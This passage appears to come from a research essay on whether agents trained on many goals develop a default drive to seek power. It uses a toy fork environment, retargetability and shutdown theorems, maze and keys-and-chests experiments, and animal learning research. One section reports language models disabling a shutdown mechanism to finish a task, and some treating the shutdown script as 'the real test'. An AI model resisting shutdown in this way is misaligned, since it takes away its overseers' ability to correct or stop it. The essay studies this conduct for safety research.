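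A planner works out from the new layout that the hub no longer leads to B. An agent relying on stored values still estimates that turning right is worth 0.81, more than the corridor, so it goes to the hub and gets stuck. Under the learning rule given earlier, with a step size of 0.1, each step of waiting there lowers the hub's stored value by 1%. After 21 steps, the agent rates the corridor higher and takes it on its next attempt.

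An agent that wanted the hub would know it couldn't reach B from there. The agent with κ = 0.2, which made no mistakes on its training goals, would fail this test if it kept its old bonus for the hub. It could expect 1.22 from going to the hub and waiting, and 0.98 from taking the corridor and staying at B, assuming the corridor carried no bonus.

Researchers would have to check the agent's predictions as well as its behaviour, after it has learned to predict that the hub is useless but before training has had much time to change what it pursues. Further training gives no reward for visits to the hub, so it might eventually remove a want as well as a stored value. A habit of turning right could also persist while the critic's predictions were correct, much as the CoinRun actor kept running past the place its critic rated highest. Researchers could tell that habit apart from an attraction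 to the hub by swapping the passages at the start.

Sealing the exits also removes the power the hub gives an agent, so an agent that wanted power in general might lose interest in the hub as quickly as a planner would. To detect such an agent, the experimenter could leave the exits open but have them lead to three empty rooms that are never goals, with B, C and D still at the end of the corridor. The hub would then offer three options, none useful for the agent's goal. If the agent knew this and still went to the hub when the exits were open, but not when they were sealed, it would be seeking the options themselves.

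## What it shows that the agent can be given a new goal

The retargeting reply challenges premise 4, which requires that a desire for power keep steering the agent even when power doesn't serve its goal. According to the reply, an agent that turns left for A, giving up the hub and everything beyond it, can't have such a desire.

The reply also explains why training should produce such an agent. An agent that turned right for every goal would earn nothing when its goal was A, so its average return would fall from 0.8325 to 0.6075. Training strengthens moves that lead to reward, so it would weaken the pull towards the hub. Goals B, C and D also work against a desire to stay at the hub, because the agent has to leave it to reach them.

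This is a good argument against a strong drive, but a mild one could remain. In the previous section, the agent with a small bonus for useful states (κ = 0.2) still made the best move for all four goals. When an agent turns left for A, this shows only that its goal outweighs any attraction to the hub. Training penalises a drive only when it loses reward, so it can leave a mild drive like this one in place.

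### Where training would leave a drive alone

A drive can determine which of several equally good plans an agent chooses without making the agent do any worse. Suppose we add a goal E that the agent can reach in two moves, through either A or the hub. Both routes are worth 0.81, so an agent with even a slight preference for the hub would always go that way, and training would have nothing to correct. If the route through the hub were one step longer, the preference would reduce the value of the agent's route by 0.081 whenever E was the goal, and training could correct it.

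Some goals also leave the agent time to spare. If the agent earned 1 for reaching its goal within ten moves, with no discount for delay, then with goal B it could enter the hub, wait there for eight moves and still earn full reward. Many real tasks have a deadline or a passing mark, and an agent that can meet it easily has time or resources left for other things.

Training on a goal does little to change a drive if the goal seldom comes up. We saw earlier that if an agent with goal A turns left half the time, training raises the number that sets its odds of turning left by an average of 0.225 per episode. If the agent already turns right 99% of the time, the average increase is 0.009, because it rarely tries the left turn and finds the reward. If A is the goal in one episode in a hundred, the average over all episodes is 0.00009. The agent could keep turning right when its goal is A and lose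 only about 1% of the available reward.

More practice on a goal doesn't always help much. In Dash's grid experiments, networks that trained equally often on every goal succeeded 31% of the time for goals on the edge of the grid and 40% of the time for goals in the interior. Making each edge goal about three times as likely as an interior goal during training raised the success rate for edge goals to 34% and lowered the rate for interior goals to 37%.

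Training does not directly shape how the agent responds to a goal input it never received. An agent given a blank goal input still receives some numbers, and what it does depends on how the network processes them. If those numbers leave it guided only by the goal-averaged value, the agent will go to the hub and stay there. If they resemble the code for A, it will turn left. An unfamiliar goal could have either effect, depending on which familiar goals its code resembles. Going to the hub in these cases would be better evidence of a drive if the agent still went there after learning that the hub led to none of its possible goals.

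### When the goal has too little influence

An agent may also go to the hub because its goal changes its values too little. Suppose it rates each state by

b(s) + λ · (V(s,g) − b(s))

where b(s) is the goal-averaged value and λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the agent uses the correct value for its goal. When λ is 0, it ignores the goal and uses the average.

If the goal is A, the hub's rating is 0.675 − 0.675λ and A's is 0.25 + 0.75λ. When λ is below about 0.30, the hub has the higher rating, so the agent turns right, although it can't reach A from the hub.

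| λ | Rating of the hub, goal A | Rating of A, goal A | First move, goal A | What the agent does at the hub, goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.25 | Right | Waits |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Right | Waits |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.63 | Left | Waits |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Left | Goes to B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Left | Goes to B |

The last column is for an agent that looks one move ahead. This agent leaves the hub for B only when λ is above about 0.81. Between 0.30 and 0.81, it passes the test by turning left for A, but it stays at the hub for the other three goals. Success with goal A therefore doesn't show that the goal has its full influence.

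The agent misgeneralises value by applying what it learned about the hub from three goals to a fourth goal, for which it is false. When λ is 0.2, the agent expects 0.54 from the hub with goal A, but it will get nothing. The agent can make this mistake without a separate desire for the hub.

It still makes the same choices as an agent that has the correct values and adds a bonus for useful states. Dividing the formula by λ doesn't change which state has the highest rating, and gives V(s,g) + κb(s), where κ = (1 − λ)/λ. A λ of 0.30 corresponds to a κ of about 2.4, the amount we previously had to add to make an agent with goal A turn right. We therefore can't distinguish a weak goal signal from an added bonus from these choices alone. The test in the previous section, which makes the hub useless and checks the agent's predictions as well as its moves, would help.

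The formula also gives the expected return from the hub and from A for an agent that is unsure of its goal but expects to learn it on reaching either one. Suppose the agent trusts the goal input with probability λ and otherwise considers all four goals equally likely. Going to the hub is better when λ is below 0.30, because it keeps three goals within reach. If the agent will never learn more about its goal, it should turn left for any λ, because A is at least as likely as any other goal and is one step closer.

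In Dash's networks, the goal often had too little influence on the agent's behavior. In 54% of the 7,760 combinations of trained network and goal, at least half of the grid eventually led to a single cell or loop other than the goal, and the agent reached its goal from only 7% of starting cells. In another 17% of combinations, at least three quarters of the grid led to the goal, and the agent succeeded from 94% of starting cells. Each network had only 500 training episodes, so these results show how a poorly trained goal-conditioned agent can fail, but not that it is drawn to power. In one example that Dash maps, the competing loop was in the upper part of the grid rather than in the middle, from which an agent can reach most goals quickly.

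### Redirecting a network from inside

If an agent keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, an experimenter should be able to change its goal and leave its other abilities intact. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes an attempt to do this with a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. The network's only input is a picture of the maze, so the position of the cheese in the picture serves as its goal input. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, in mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close by.

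The experimenters looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze, and 11 of them tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mainly carried information about where the cheese was.

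The single activation that could redirect the mouse is one of 32,768 in this layer and belongs to one of these 11 channels. To measure how well the edits worked, the experimenters calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to a target. Averaged over all targets in 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after some detours. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the experimenters had not found.

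The mouse resisted edits that targeted places far from its route to the top right corner, so the experimenters also tried to change the corner's pull directly. They calculated a pattern of activity associated with the corner and added it to the network, which made the mouse more likely to go there. Subtracting the pattern did not make the mouse less likely to go there. When they subtracted a similar pattern for the cheese, the mouse often ignored the cheese.

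This mouse can be given a new goal, yet it has a default destination that can compete with it. So being able to redirect an agent is not enough to refute premise 4. But according to the retargeting reply, a default will weaken if following it often makes the agent do worse in training. That never happened to this mouse, because going to the corner was always a good way to find the cheese.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a similar study of an agent trained to play a game called Heist. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and open the matching locks to reach a gem. After training, the experimenter built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put the keys and the gem in separate arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected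 the blue key in 93% of trials. The experimenter then tried to redirect it by adding the same number to every activation in a layer.

| Change to the network | Target | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue key | 93% |
| Added 4.8 throughout a late layer | Green key | 94% |
| Subtracted 5.8 throughout the same layer | Red key | 52% |
| Added 0.3 throughout an early layer | Red key | 75% |
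| Best result in the first layer | Gem | 50% |
| Best result in the late layer | Gem | 3% |

In another test, the experimenter set the activations for three arms of the maze to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the other three. Setting activations to zero keeps them within their normal range, but the added numbers take the network outside its normal operating conditions. The experimenter also could not easily predict which number would lead to which target. All these results come from one small network in one game.

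The agent pursued the blue key even in a maze without locks, where the key was no longer a means to anything. As with the mouse, training had given it no reason to stop, because every key it saw in training had a lock. The agent strongly preferred the blue key in ordinary use, but adding one number could redirect it to the green key.

A study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, gives more direct support to the idea that knowledge and goals are separate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that a trained network has connections that encode how each possible move changes a position, and that it uses them to build plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal squares. The network can therefore use the same knowledge of movement for a goal anywhere on the board. But a network like this could still favour one of two equally good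 plans, and a drive for power could persist as that preference.

### Retargetability as a cause of power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, whereas the reply gives it as a reason not to expect a drive for power. Their theorem covers any procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes and depends on a parameter, such as a reward function or a goal. In the fork, one set contains only A and the other contains B, C and D.

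Let θ be the parameter. We can rearrange it by swapping the labels of outcomes. For example, swapping A and B turns the goal "reach A" into "reach B". A procedure is retargetable n times from the first set to the second if, for every θ that makes it favour the first set, there are n swaps that meet three conditions:

1. After each swap, the procedure favours the second set.
2. Each swap produces a parameter that the procedure can actually receive.
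3. Different swaps never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different values of θ.

When the theorem's conditions hold, at least n times as many rearrangements of any θ favour the second set as the first. The proof starts with the k rearrangements that favour the first set. Each of the n swaps turns these into k rearrangements that favour the second. The third condition ensures that no two of the resulting rearrangements are the same, so at least nk favour the second set.

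In the fork, the agent turns left only if its goal is "reach A". Swapping A with B, C or D gives three different goals, each of which makes it turn right, to the hub. The agent is retargetable three times, so three times as many goals take it to the hub as to A.

The agent doesn't have to choose well for this to hold. One that picked its final destination at random would go to the hub three times out of four. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a procedure that receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the first set only if the number is 1. It has no goals, but it chooses the second set for most inputs. Their "stubborn" procedure always chooses the first set, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

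The tendency towards the hub also depends on what the parameter can change. At the start of the fork, the agent can only turn left or right. If the parameter could only swap the rewards for these two moves, each would be best equally often, and there would be no tendency towards the hub. The tendency appears when the parameter can redirect the agent to any of the four final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible moves. If only one first move kept the character alive, an agent that could be retargeted only between moves would usually choose a fatal one, while an agent that could be retargeted between later outcomes would usually stay alive.

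Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to apply the theorem to training, with the reward function as the parameter. An early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't make it do so. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If a key has a higher reward than the sword, the trained agent collects the key and stays in the first room. If the experimenter swaps the two rewards, the agent leaves to get the sword. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward functions.

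Like the earlier count of rearranged reward functions, this theorem does not account for how often a trainer uses each parameter. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results may not be worrying if the system is aligned with human interests, and that the results do not apply if the system's decisions are not retargetable.

An agent can therefore tend to seek power across goals without having a default drive for power. The optimal agent in the fork has no attachment to the hub, so it meets all the theorem's conditions but does not satisfy premise 4.

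### From goals that people choose to goals that agents learn

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) applies this theorem to a goal that an agent learns in training, which may differ from the one its trainer intended. The paper starts from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. It assumes that the agent learns one of these functions and that each is equally likely.

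The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose it can carry on in any of three new rooms, each of which it can revisit as often as it likes. Krakovna and Kramár take a learned reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, and swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for one of the rooms. The agent visited neither in training, so the new function fits its training record equally well. Carrying on is now better, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly in the room but could collect it only once by shutting down. Each of the three rooms gives a different new function, so at least three times as many compatible reward functions favour carrying on as favour shutting down.

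The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. The new situation must also be one from which the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. That is impossible in the fork, because training covers every state. An agent trained on many goals is likely to have visited more of its environment, which leaves fewer states whose rewards can be swapped without affecting its training record.

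The assumption that the agent learns a random compatible goal is harder to justify. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the result replaces the idealisation of an optimal agent with that of an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training. It leaves open whether leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Turner has objected that trained networks may not act on reward functions at all, as his comment on the CoinRun actor and critic suggested.

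Even if the theorem predicts what trained agents will do, avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking power over people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown would lead to taking power if agents thought they had to disempower humanity completely to avoid being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the point of his bank-robbery example to shutdown, arguing that an agent may also care about what people want, which could conflict with staying switched on. He adds that many goals would suffer in a catastrophe, so a general reason to avoid shutdown may not apply when staying switched on would cause one.

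### Whether the source of power-seeking matters

In the comments on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two people disagreed about whether it matters if an agent has a default drive for power when it would seek power for most of its goals anyway. The post discusses experiments from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, in which language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

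One of the post's authors distinguished two explanations for such behaviour. In narrow instrumental convergence, the model tries to stay on because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. In general instrumental convergence, which is close to a default drive, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this.

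The other commenter thought the difference had little bearing on the risk. Even if a model received a different goal in each context and carried none over, it could work out each time that staying on and gaining power would help, so its behaviour would be much the same. The commenter also doubted that instructions could solve the problem. Instructions might stop a model from resisting shutdown, but people would have to think of every other harmful means it could use. The commenter expected this kind of reasoning to become more influential as developers trained models on longer tasks.

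The author replied, "This is a crux for me." If developers control the goals a model has in each context, they can also give it constraints that take precedence over those goals, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood its intent and the consequences. Such an instruction might not override an intrinsic goal that carried over between contexts. Thorstad illustrates how a request can change what an animal does with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

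Adding a constraint to the fork shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose the goal is B, but the trainer tells the agent to stay out of the hub and penalises it for entering. Without a drive, the agent will obey if the penalty is above 0.9, because that is what the hub is worth for reaching B. Now suppose the agent also receives the bonus κb(s) at every step. A bonus small enough to leave its behaviour on the four training goals unchanged raises the necessary penalty to at most 1.0, so in this example a drive that passes training hardly weakens the constraint. But if training had failed to test the drive and κ were 1, the penalty would have to be above 4.25, and a trainer who didn't know about the drive could easily set it too low.

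The other commenter's worry would remain even without a drive. If the map had a second hub with the same exits, an agent with goal B could use it without breaking the instruction about the first. The trainer would need a more general constraint, and the agent would have to recognise when it applied. Another commenter asked whether the models would stop avoiding shutdown if they were told that their real goal was to obey the user's intent. The reply was that they wouldn't, because they didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Some models had concluded that disabling the shutdown script was the real test.

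The source of power-seeking therefore affects what developers can do about it. If it comes only from the goals they supply, they can reduce it by choosing limited goals and constraints that the agent understands. If the agent has a default drive, it may also seek power when its goal gives it no reason to, and changing the goal won't remove the drive. One commenter suggested using further training to give a model a drive on purpose, then seeing how the model behaved when instructions conflicted with that drive. One of the post's authors expected resistance to shutdown to be stronger in that case.

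## Means that came to be pursued for themselves in animals, people and game-playing agents

Animals and people have many needs, and some means serve most of them. If they come to want such means even when no need requires them, an agent trained on many goals might do the same. Money is the standard example of a means that people come to want for itself.

### Rewards that stand for many others

A reinforcer is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon from the start. If a light comes on each time the pigeon gets food, the light becomes what psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer, and the pigeon will learn new behaviour just to switch it on. The light becomes a reinforcer because of what usually follows it, much as the hub in the fork gets its value from what usually follows it.

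In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how something that accompanies many kinds of reward becomes reinforcing itself. As *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) explains his idea, the effect no longer depends on whether the learner lacks any particular one of those rewards. Food motivates only someone who is hungry, but money can motivate a person who is hungry, cold or bored. Skinner called such things generalised reinforcers. His other examples included attention, approval and the submissiveness of other people, which is close to power in the everyday sense. He later wrote in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that money reinforces people "even when they do not exchange it for other things".

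If Skinner was right, a learner with many needs can acquire something like a default drive. But much of what he described could also happen without one. Suppose a person has five needs that money can meet, and each is pressing 20% of the time, independently of the others. At least one is then pressing 67% of the time, and the person will also be hungry again tomorrow. So someone who works for money when they aren't hungry may still want it only for what it will buy.

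A generalised reinforcer also keeps most of its value when one of its uses disappears. The pigeon's light soon stops working as a reinforcer if the food stops, because it led only to food. In the fork, sealing only the exit to B lowers the hub's average value from 0.675 to 0.45, which is still well above the 0.25 at A. A learner that stored a single value for the hub would therefore still go there when it needed B, even though the exit to B was sealed. A goal-conditioned agent can avoid this mistake by storing a separate value for each goal. With experience, the hub's value for B would fall to 0, while its values for C and D would stay at 0.9.

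### Motives that outlive their origins

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor may go to sea to earn a living, then become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A miser may learn thrift when he is poor and keep hoarding after he is rich. Allport called this functional autonomy. He was opposing psychologists who traced every adult interest to a short list of instincts that all people share.

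Several of his examples come from experiments. Rats that had learned a task only because they were hungry often went on performing it after they were full. Other rats kept taking a long and difficult path for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In industrial research, workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace after the incentive ended.

These examples show that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but most don't show that the learner wanted the means. The rats on the long path may have been following a habit, or they may have stored a high value for the path that took time to correct. The workers may simply have become used to the pace. The sailor is a better example because he misses the sea, but Allport offers him as a familiar type of person, not as a case that anyone studied.

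The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that if a means can turn into a motive, skills should become stronger motives as people perfect them, yet people usually walk, speak and dress for some other purpose, however well they do it. Allport accepted that this was a problem. In his revised theory, a skill motivates people only while they are still learning it. A new driver is eager to master driving, but an experienced one drives to get somewhere. Interests such as art, science and religion keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes them.

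On this theory, going to the hub would be unlikely to become a motive, because a trained agent does it perfectly and finishes when it arrives. Acquiring resources would be more likely to become one, because there are always more to acquire. But Allport's explanation relies on a tension that people feel when something is unfinished, and nothing in the learning rules described earlier produces such a tension. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect the same pattern in a network.

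### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley compare two explanations for why money motivates people so strongly when it has no biological use of its own. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, which they consider too short for people to have evolved an instinct for it.

According to Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also acts on motives that evolved for something else, much as saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. Male grayling butterflies likewise pursue cardboard discs that look enough like females to trigger courtship. Lea and Webley conclude that Tool Theory alone can't explain everything people do with money, but that the two theories together can. They suggest that money acts on instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

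The knowledge reply is a kind of Tool Theory about agents, because it treats the hub as valuable only for what it leads to. Lea and Webley classify the accounts of Skinner and Allport as drug theories, but add that a cognitive psychologist could see Skinner's tokens as means to an end, in which case the same facts about learning would support Tool Theory. Evidence that people or animals learned to work for tokens is therefore not enough to decide between the two theories. Similarly, evidence that a network scores the hub highly is not enough to decide whether premise 3 is true.

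Lea and Webley cite brain-imaging evidence that offers of immediate money activated parts of the brain associated with immediate reward, although the money came as tokens for an online bookshop and any purchase would take days to arrive. They see this as the opposite of what Tool Theory predicts. But a critic in an actor-critic agent also gives the hub a high value before any reward arrives, simply because the hub predicts reward. If the brain activity reflects a prediction of this kind, it is compatible with Tool Theory.

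Their paper appeared with published objections. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) argues that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to reveal much about money, since it doesn't clearly classify even sex, food and drugs themselves. It adds that problem gamblers seem to be literally like drug addicts. Ainslie (2006), in *What good are facts?*, agrees that money has an emotional value beyond the goods it buys, but doubts that this value must come from instincts for altruism or play.

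Lea and Webley write that, with enough ingenuity, either metaphor could probably cover all the facts. They add that if Tool Theory failed, Drug Theory would still not be satisfactory, only the best biological explanation available. The case of money therefore gives some support to the idea that people can want a means for its own sake, but it does not show whether the means' usefulness for many purposes produced that want.

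### Working for something that has lost its worth

Psychologists later developed a more careful version of the test with well-fed rats, called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to work for some outcome, such as a food pellet. The experimenter then makes the outcome unattractive, usually by feeding the animal as much of it as it will eat or by making the animal ill after it eats some. Finally, the animal can work again, but the work no longer produces anything, so the animal can't learn during the test that working leads to something it no longer wants. If the animal works less than before, it must be using what it already knows about the outcome.

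In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats with two kinds of pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and got the other kind whatever they did. The experimenters then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to turn some against the earned pellets and others against the free ones. When the rats were given the lever again, but no pellets, those averse to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did. Both groups had been made ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats knew which pellet the lever produced and used that knowledge.

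Adams then found that rats with much more practice kept pressing despite the aversion. Researchers usually take this as a sign that long training turns purposeful action into habit. The effect has been hard to reproduce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it by training people for longer.

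These experiments suggest that animals can pursue a means only for what it leads to, at least early in training. A rat can press a lever out of habit without wanting to press it, so the effect of long training doesn't show that animals come to want the means. Such habits are more like the default policies discussed earlier than like an attraction to power.

The same procedure is hard to apply to a generalised reinforcer such as money. Making someone sick of chocolate barely lowers the value of money to them, because they can spend it on something else. To test whether people want money for its own sake, an experimenter would have to make everything it could buy worthless to them. The equivalent test is easy in the fork, because sealing the hub's three exits removes all of the hub's uses at once.

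### How animals and people differ from a goal-conditioned agent

Animals aren't given explicit goals, but hunger and thirst partly serve the same function by changing what an animal looks for. Several needs can be active at once and a new one may arise at any time, so the animal has an ordinary reason to gather means it doesn't need yet. The earlier calculation for an agent unsure of its goal also covers goals that might change. Suppose an agent in the fork has goal A but knows that the trainer may redraw its goal from all four after its first move. If the chance of a redraw is above about 70%, its best choice is to turn right to the hub. An observer who knew only that the goal was A might mistake this for a drive.

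Some wants may also come directly from evolution. Money is too recent for that, but approval and influence over others are not obviously too recent, and Lea and Webley say it is reasonable to talk of a "political instinct". In their paper on goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues give the related example that people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for reproductive success. The paper also cites Singh and others, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a substitute for it. Finding some means rewarding in themselves may therefore have been an evolutionary advantage. The agent in the fork gets no such extra reward for means.

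Money also stays useful for most of its owners' lives. A person who wants it for its own sake will usually act much like one who wants it for what it buys, and may never be in a situation where the two would act differently. In the fork, the two wants lead to different actions in every fourth episode, when the goal is A and the means is useless. A miser's experience is closer to that of an agent trained only on B, C and D. If misers come to want money for itself because nothing ever corrects that want, we should expect similar wants less often in agents whose training goals regularly make the means useless.

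### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues tested a similar idea with an agent in a maze that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up keys by walking over them. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The experimenters then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where at most half of the keys were useful.

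The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening the remaining chests. Its reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned aim as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this partly because keys provided a more frequent signal than opened chests. They report the proportions of keys and chests, but not how many extra keys the agent collected.

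Of their experiments, this one comes closest to showing a means that turned into an end, but training had given the agent no reason to learn that keys could be useless. Even if it had, the pressure to stop collecting them might have been weak. The agent's discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour for an unneeded key would reduce the value of the next chest by only 2%. The loss would be much larger if the detour used up the time left for opening chests.

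The agent also had a single task, and keys were useful only for opening chests. The experiment shows that a trained agent can pursue a means too far, but it doesn't test whether this is more likely when the means is useful for many goals. Training on many goals might even prevent it, if some of the goals had nothing to do with chests.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a new version of the task and measured how many corrective examples training needs. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven of the keys were useless. They varied the share of these 10-key mazes from none to 10%, trained a comparison agent only on them, and then tested the agents in mazes with too many keys.

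With ordinary training, the agents kept putting keys first until about 10% of the training mazes had too many keys. About 10% of mazes also had to be exceptions when the cheese was usually in one corner, but only about 1% when it was usually on a dish. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, 2% was enough. The amount of contrary experience needed to remove an unwanted aim therefore varies, and a small amount may not be enough.

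Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can leave a wrong aim in place when the examples that would expose it are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent falls short of the best possible return only in a share α of its training situations. Its average return is then at most α below the best possible average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can finish training with the wrong aim. The theorem does not show that a network will tend to learn the wrong aim over the right one.

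### Training on the worst cases

The solution they propose uses regret, which is how far an agent's return in a situation falls short of the best possible return there:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the situation, such as a particular maze, and π′ ranges over all policies. The agent trains on situations that an adversary chooses because the agent's regret is highest there. If the agent ignores the chests in mazes with too many keys, the adversary supplies more of these mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see which situation it is in, and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then its return on any mixture of the situations covered is within ε of the best possible.

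They keep one goal and vary the maze, but we can apply the same idea to the fork by treating the supplied goal as part of the situation.

| Agent | Regret with goal A | Regret with goal B, C or D | Average regret if A is the goal 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best move for every goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a small bonus for useful states (κ = 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns right, then takes the correct exit if there is one | 0.9 | 0 | 0.009 |
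| Always goes to the hub and waits | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Ordinary training might not correct the third agent, because its average regret is so small. An adversary would give that agent goal A repeatedly until it learned to turn left. But neither ordinary training nor an adversary would remove the second agent's bonus, because the bonus doesn't reduce its reward on any of the four goals.

In practice, the adversary also has to estimate regret. When the most flexible adversary in the keys-and-chests experiments could calculate the best possible return exactly, it worked well in every mixture that contained some mazes with too many keys. When it used the best return the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training. With few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

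*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model agent that was given its goal in a prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached its goal. In another environment the key served no purpose, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of its attempts. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that its stated goal did not always suppress this association. A model could learn this about keys without being attracted to useful things in general.

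### Agents that set themselves many goals

Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, trained agents closer to the kind the argument is about. The agents ignored the environment's usual reward and learned to reach goals they chose from the observations the environment could produce. One method chose goals at random, another favoured places the agent had seldom visited, and a third favoured goals with an intermediate success rate. After training, a user could ask the agent to seek any observation made in the environment.

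In Cliff Walking, a small grid with a cliff along one side, the agents learned to reach every attainable goal. Their average success rate was about 80%, the highest possible, because 10 of the 48 squares were on the cliff and sent the agent back to the start. In Frozen Lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, the average success rate soon became fairly steady, but success on individual goals rose and fell widely. Success on individual goals was also unstable in a task where a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, even though that task involved no chance.

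Åström and colleagues measured how often the agents reached their goals, which does not show whether the agents preferred states with many options. To test that directly, researchers would have to give a trained agent a choice in which keeping its options open did not help it reach its goal, then see what it chose.

Their environments could be adapted for this. Entering a pit in Frozen Lake ends the episode, so the agent gives up every other goal, as it does at A in the fork. An experimenter could make a pit the goal and compare the agent's success with its success on ordinary squares that are equally hard to reach. If it did worse on pits, it might be reluctant to give up its options. As in the test with the sealed hub, the experimenter would have to check the agent's predictions, in case it had learned too low a value for pits. Even if its predictions were correct, it might be avoiding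 pits out of habit.

To rule out that habit, the experimenter could add squares that also end the episode but look nothing like pits. The agent would learn what these squares do, but they would never be goals during training. If one of them later became the goal, an agent that avoided pits only out of habit should enter it readily, while an agent that wanted to keep its options open should hesitate there too.

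Cliff Walking offers another test, because the agent can't reach the cliff squares. If one of them is the goal, every policy earns the same return, so any consistent preference must come from something other than reward for that goal. The agent would probably head for squares near the cliff, since it has learned to reach similar goals there. Going to the same well-connected squares whichever cliff square was the goal would be better evidence of a default. The agent can undo most of its moves in this grid, so adding one-way passages would make the test more sensitive.

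## Language models, whose goals arrive in the prompt

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on a huge collection of mostly human writing, called pretraining, and then train it to carry out requests, often partly through reinforcement learning on many different tasks. The finished model gets its goal from a prompt, so the argument for a default drive might apply to it, and it is by far the most widely used kind of agent for which that is the case.

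### How closely a language model resembles a goal-conditioned agent

In the earlier notation, the goal g is the request, the state s is the text so far, and an action a is the next token or a command to a tool. Each training attempt starts with a task drawn from a large collection, and the reward depends on that task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker supplies the reward, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running code against tests. The network therefore learns a policy π(a|s,g) while g changes from one attempt to the next.

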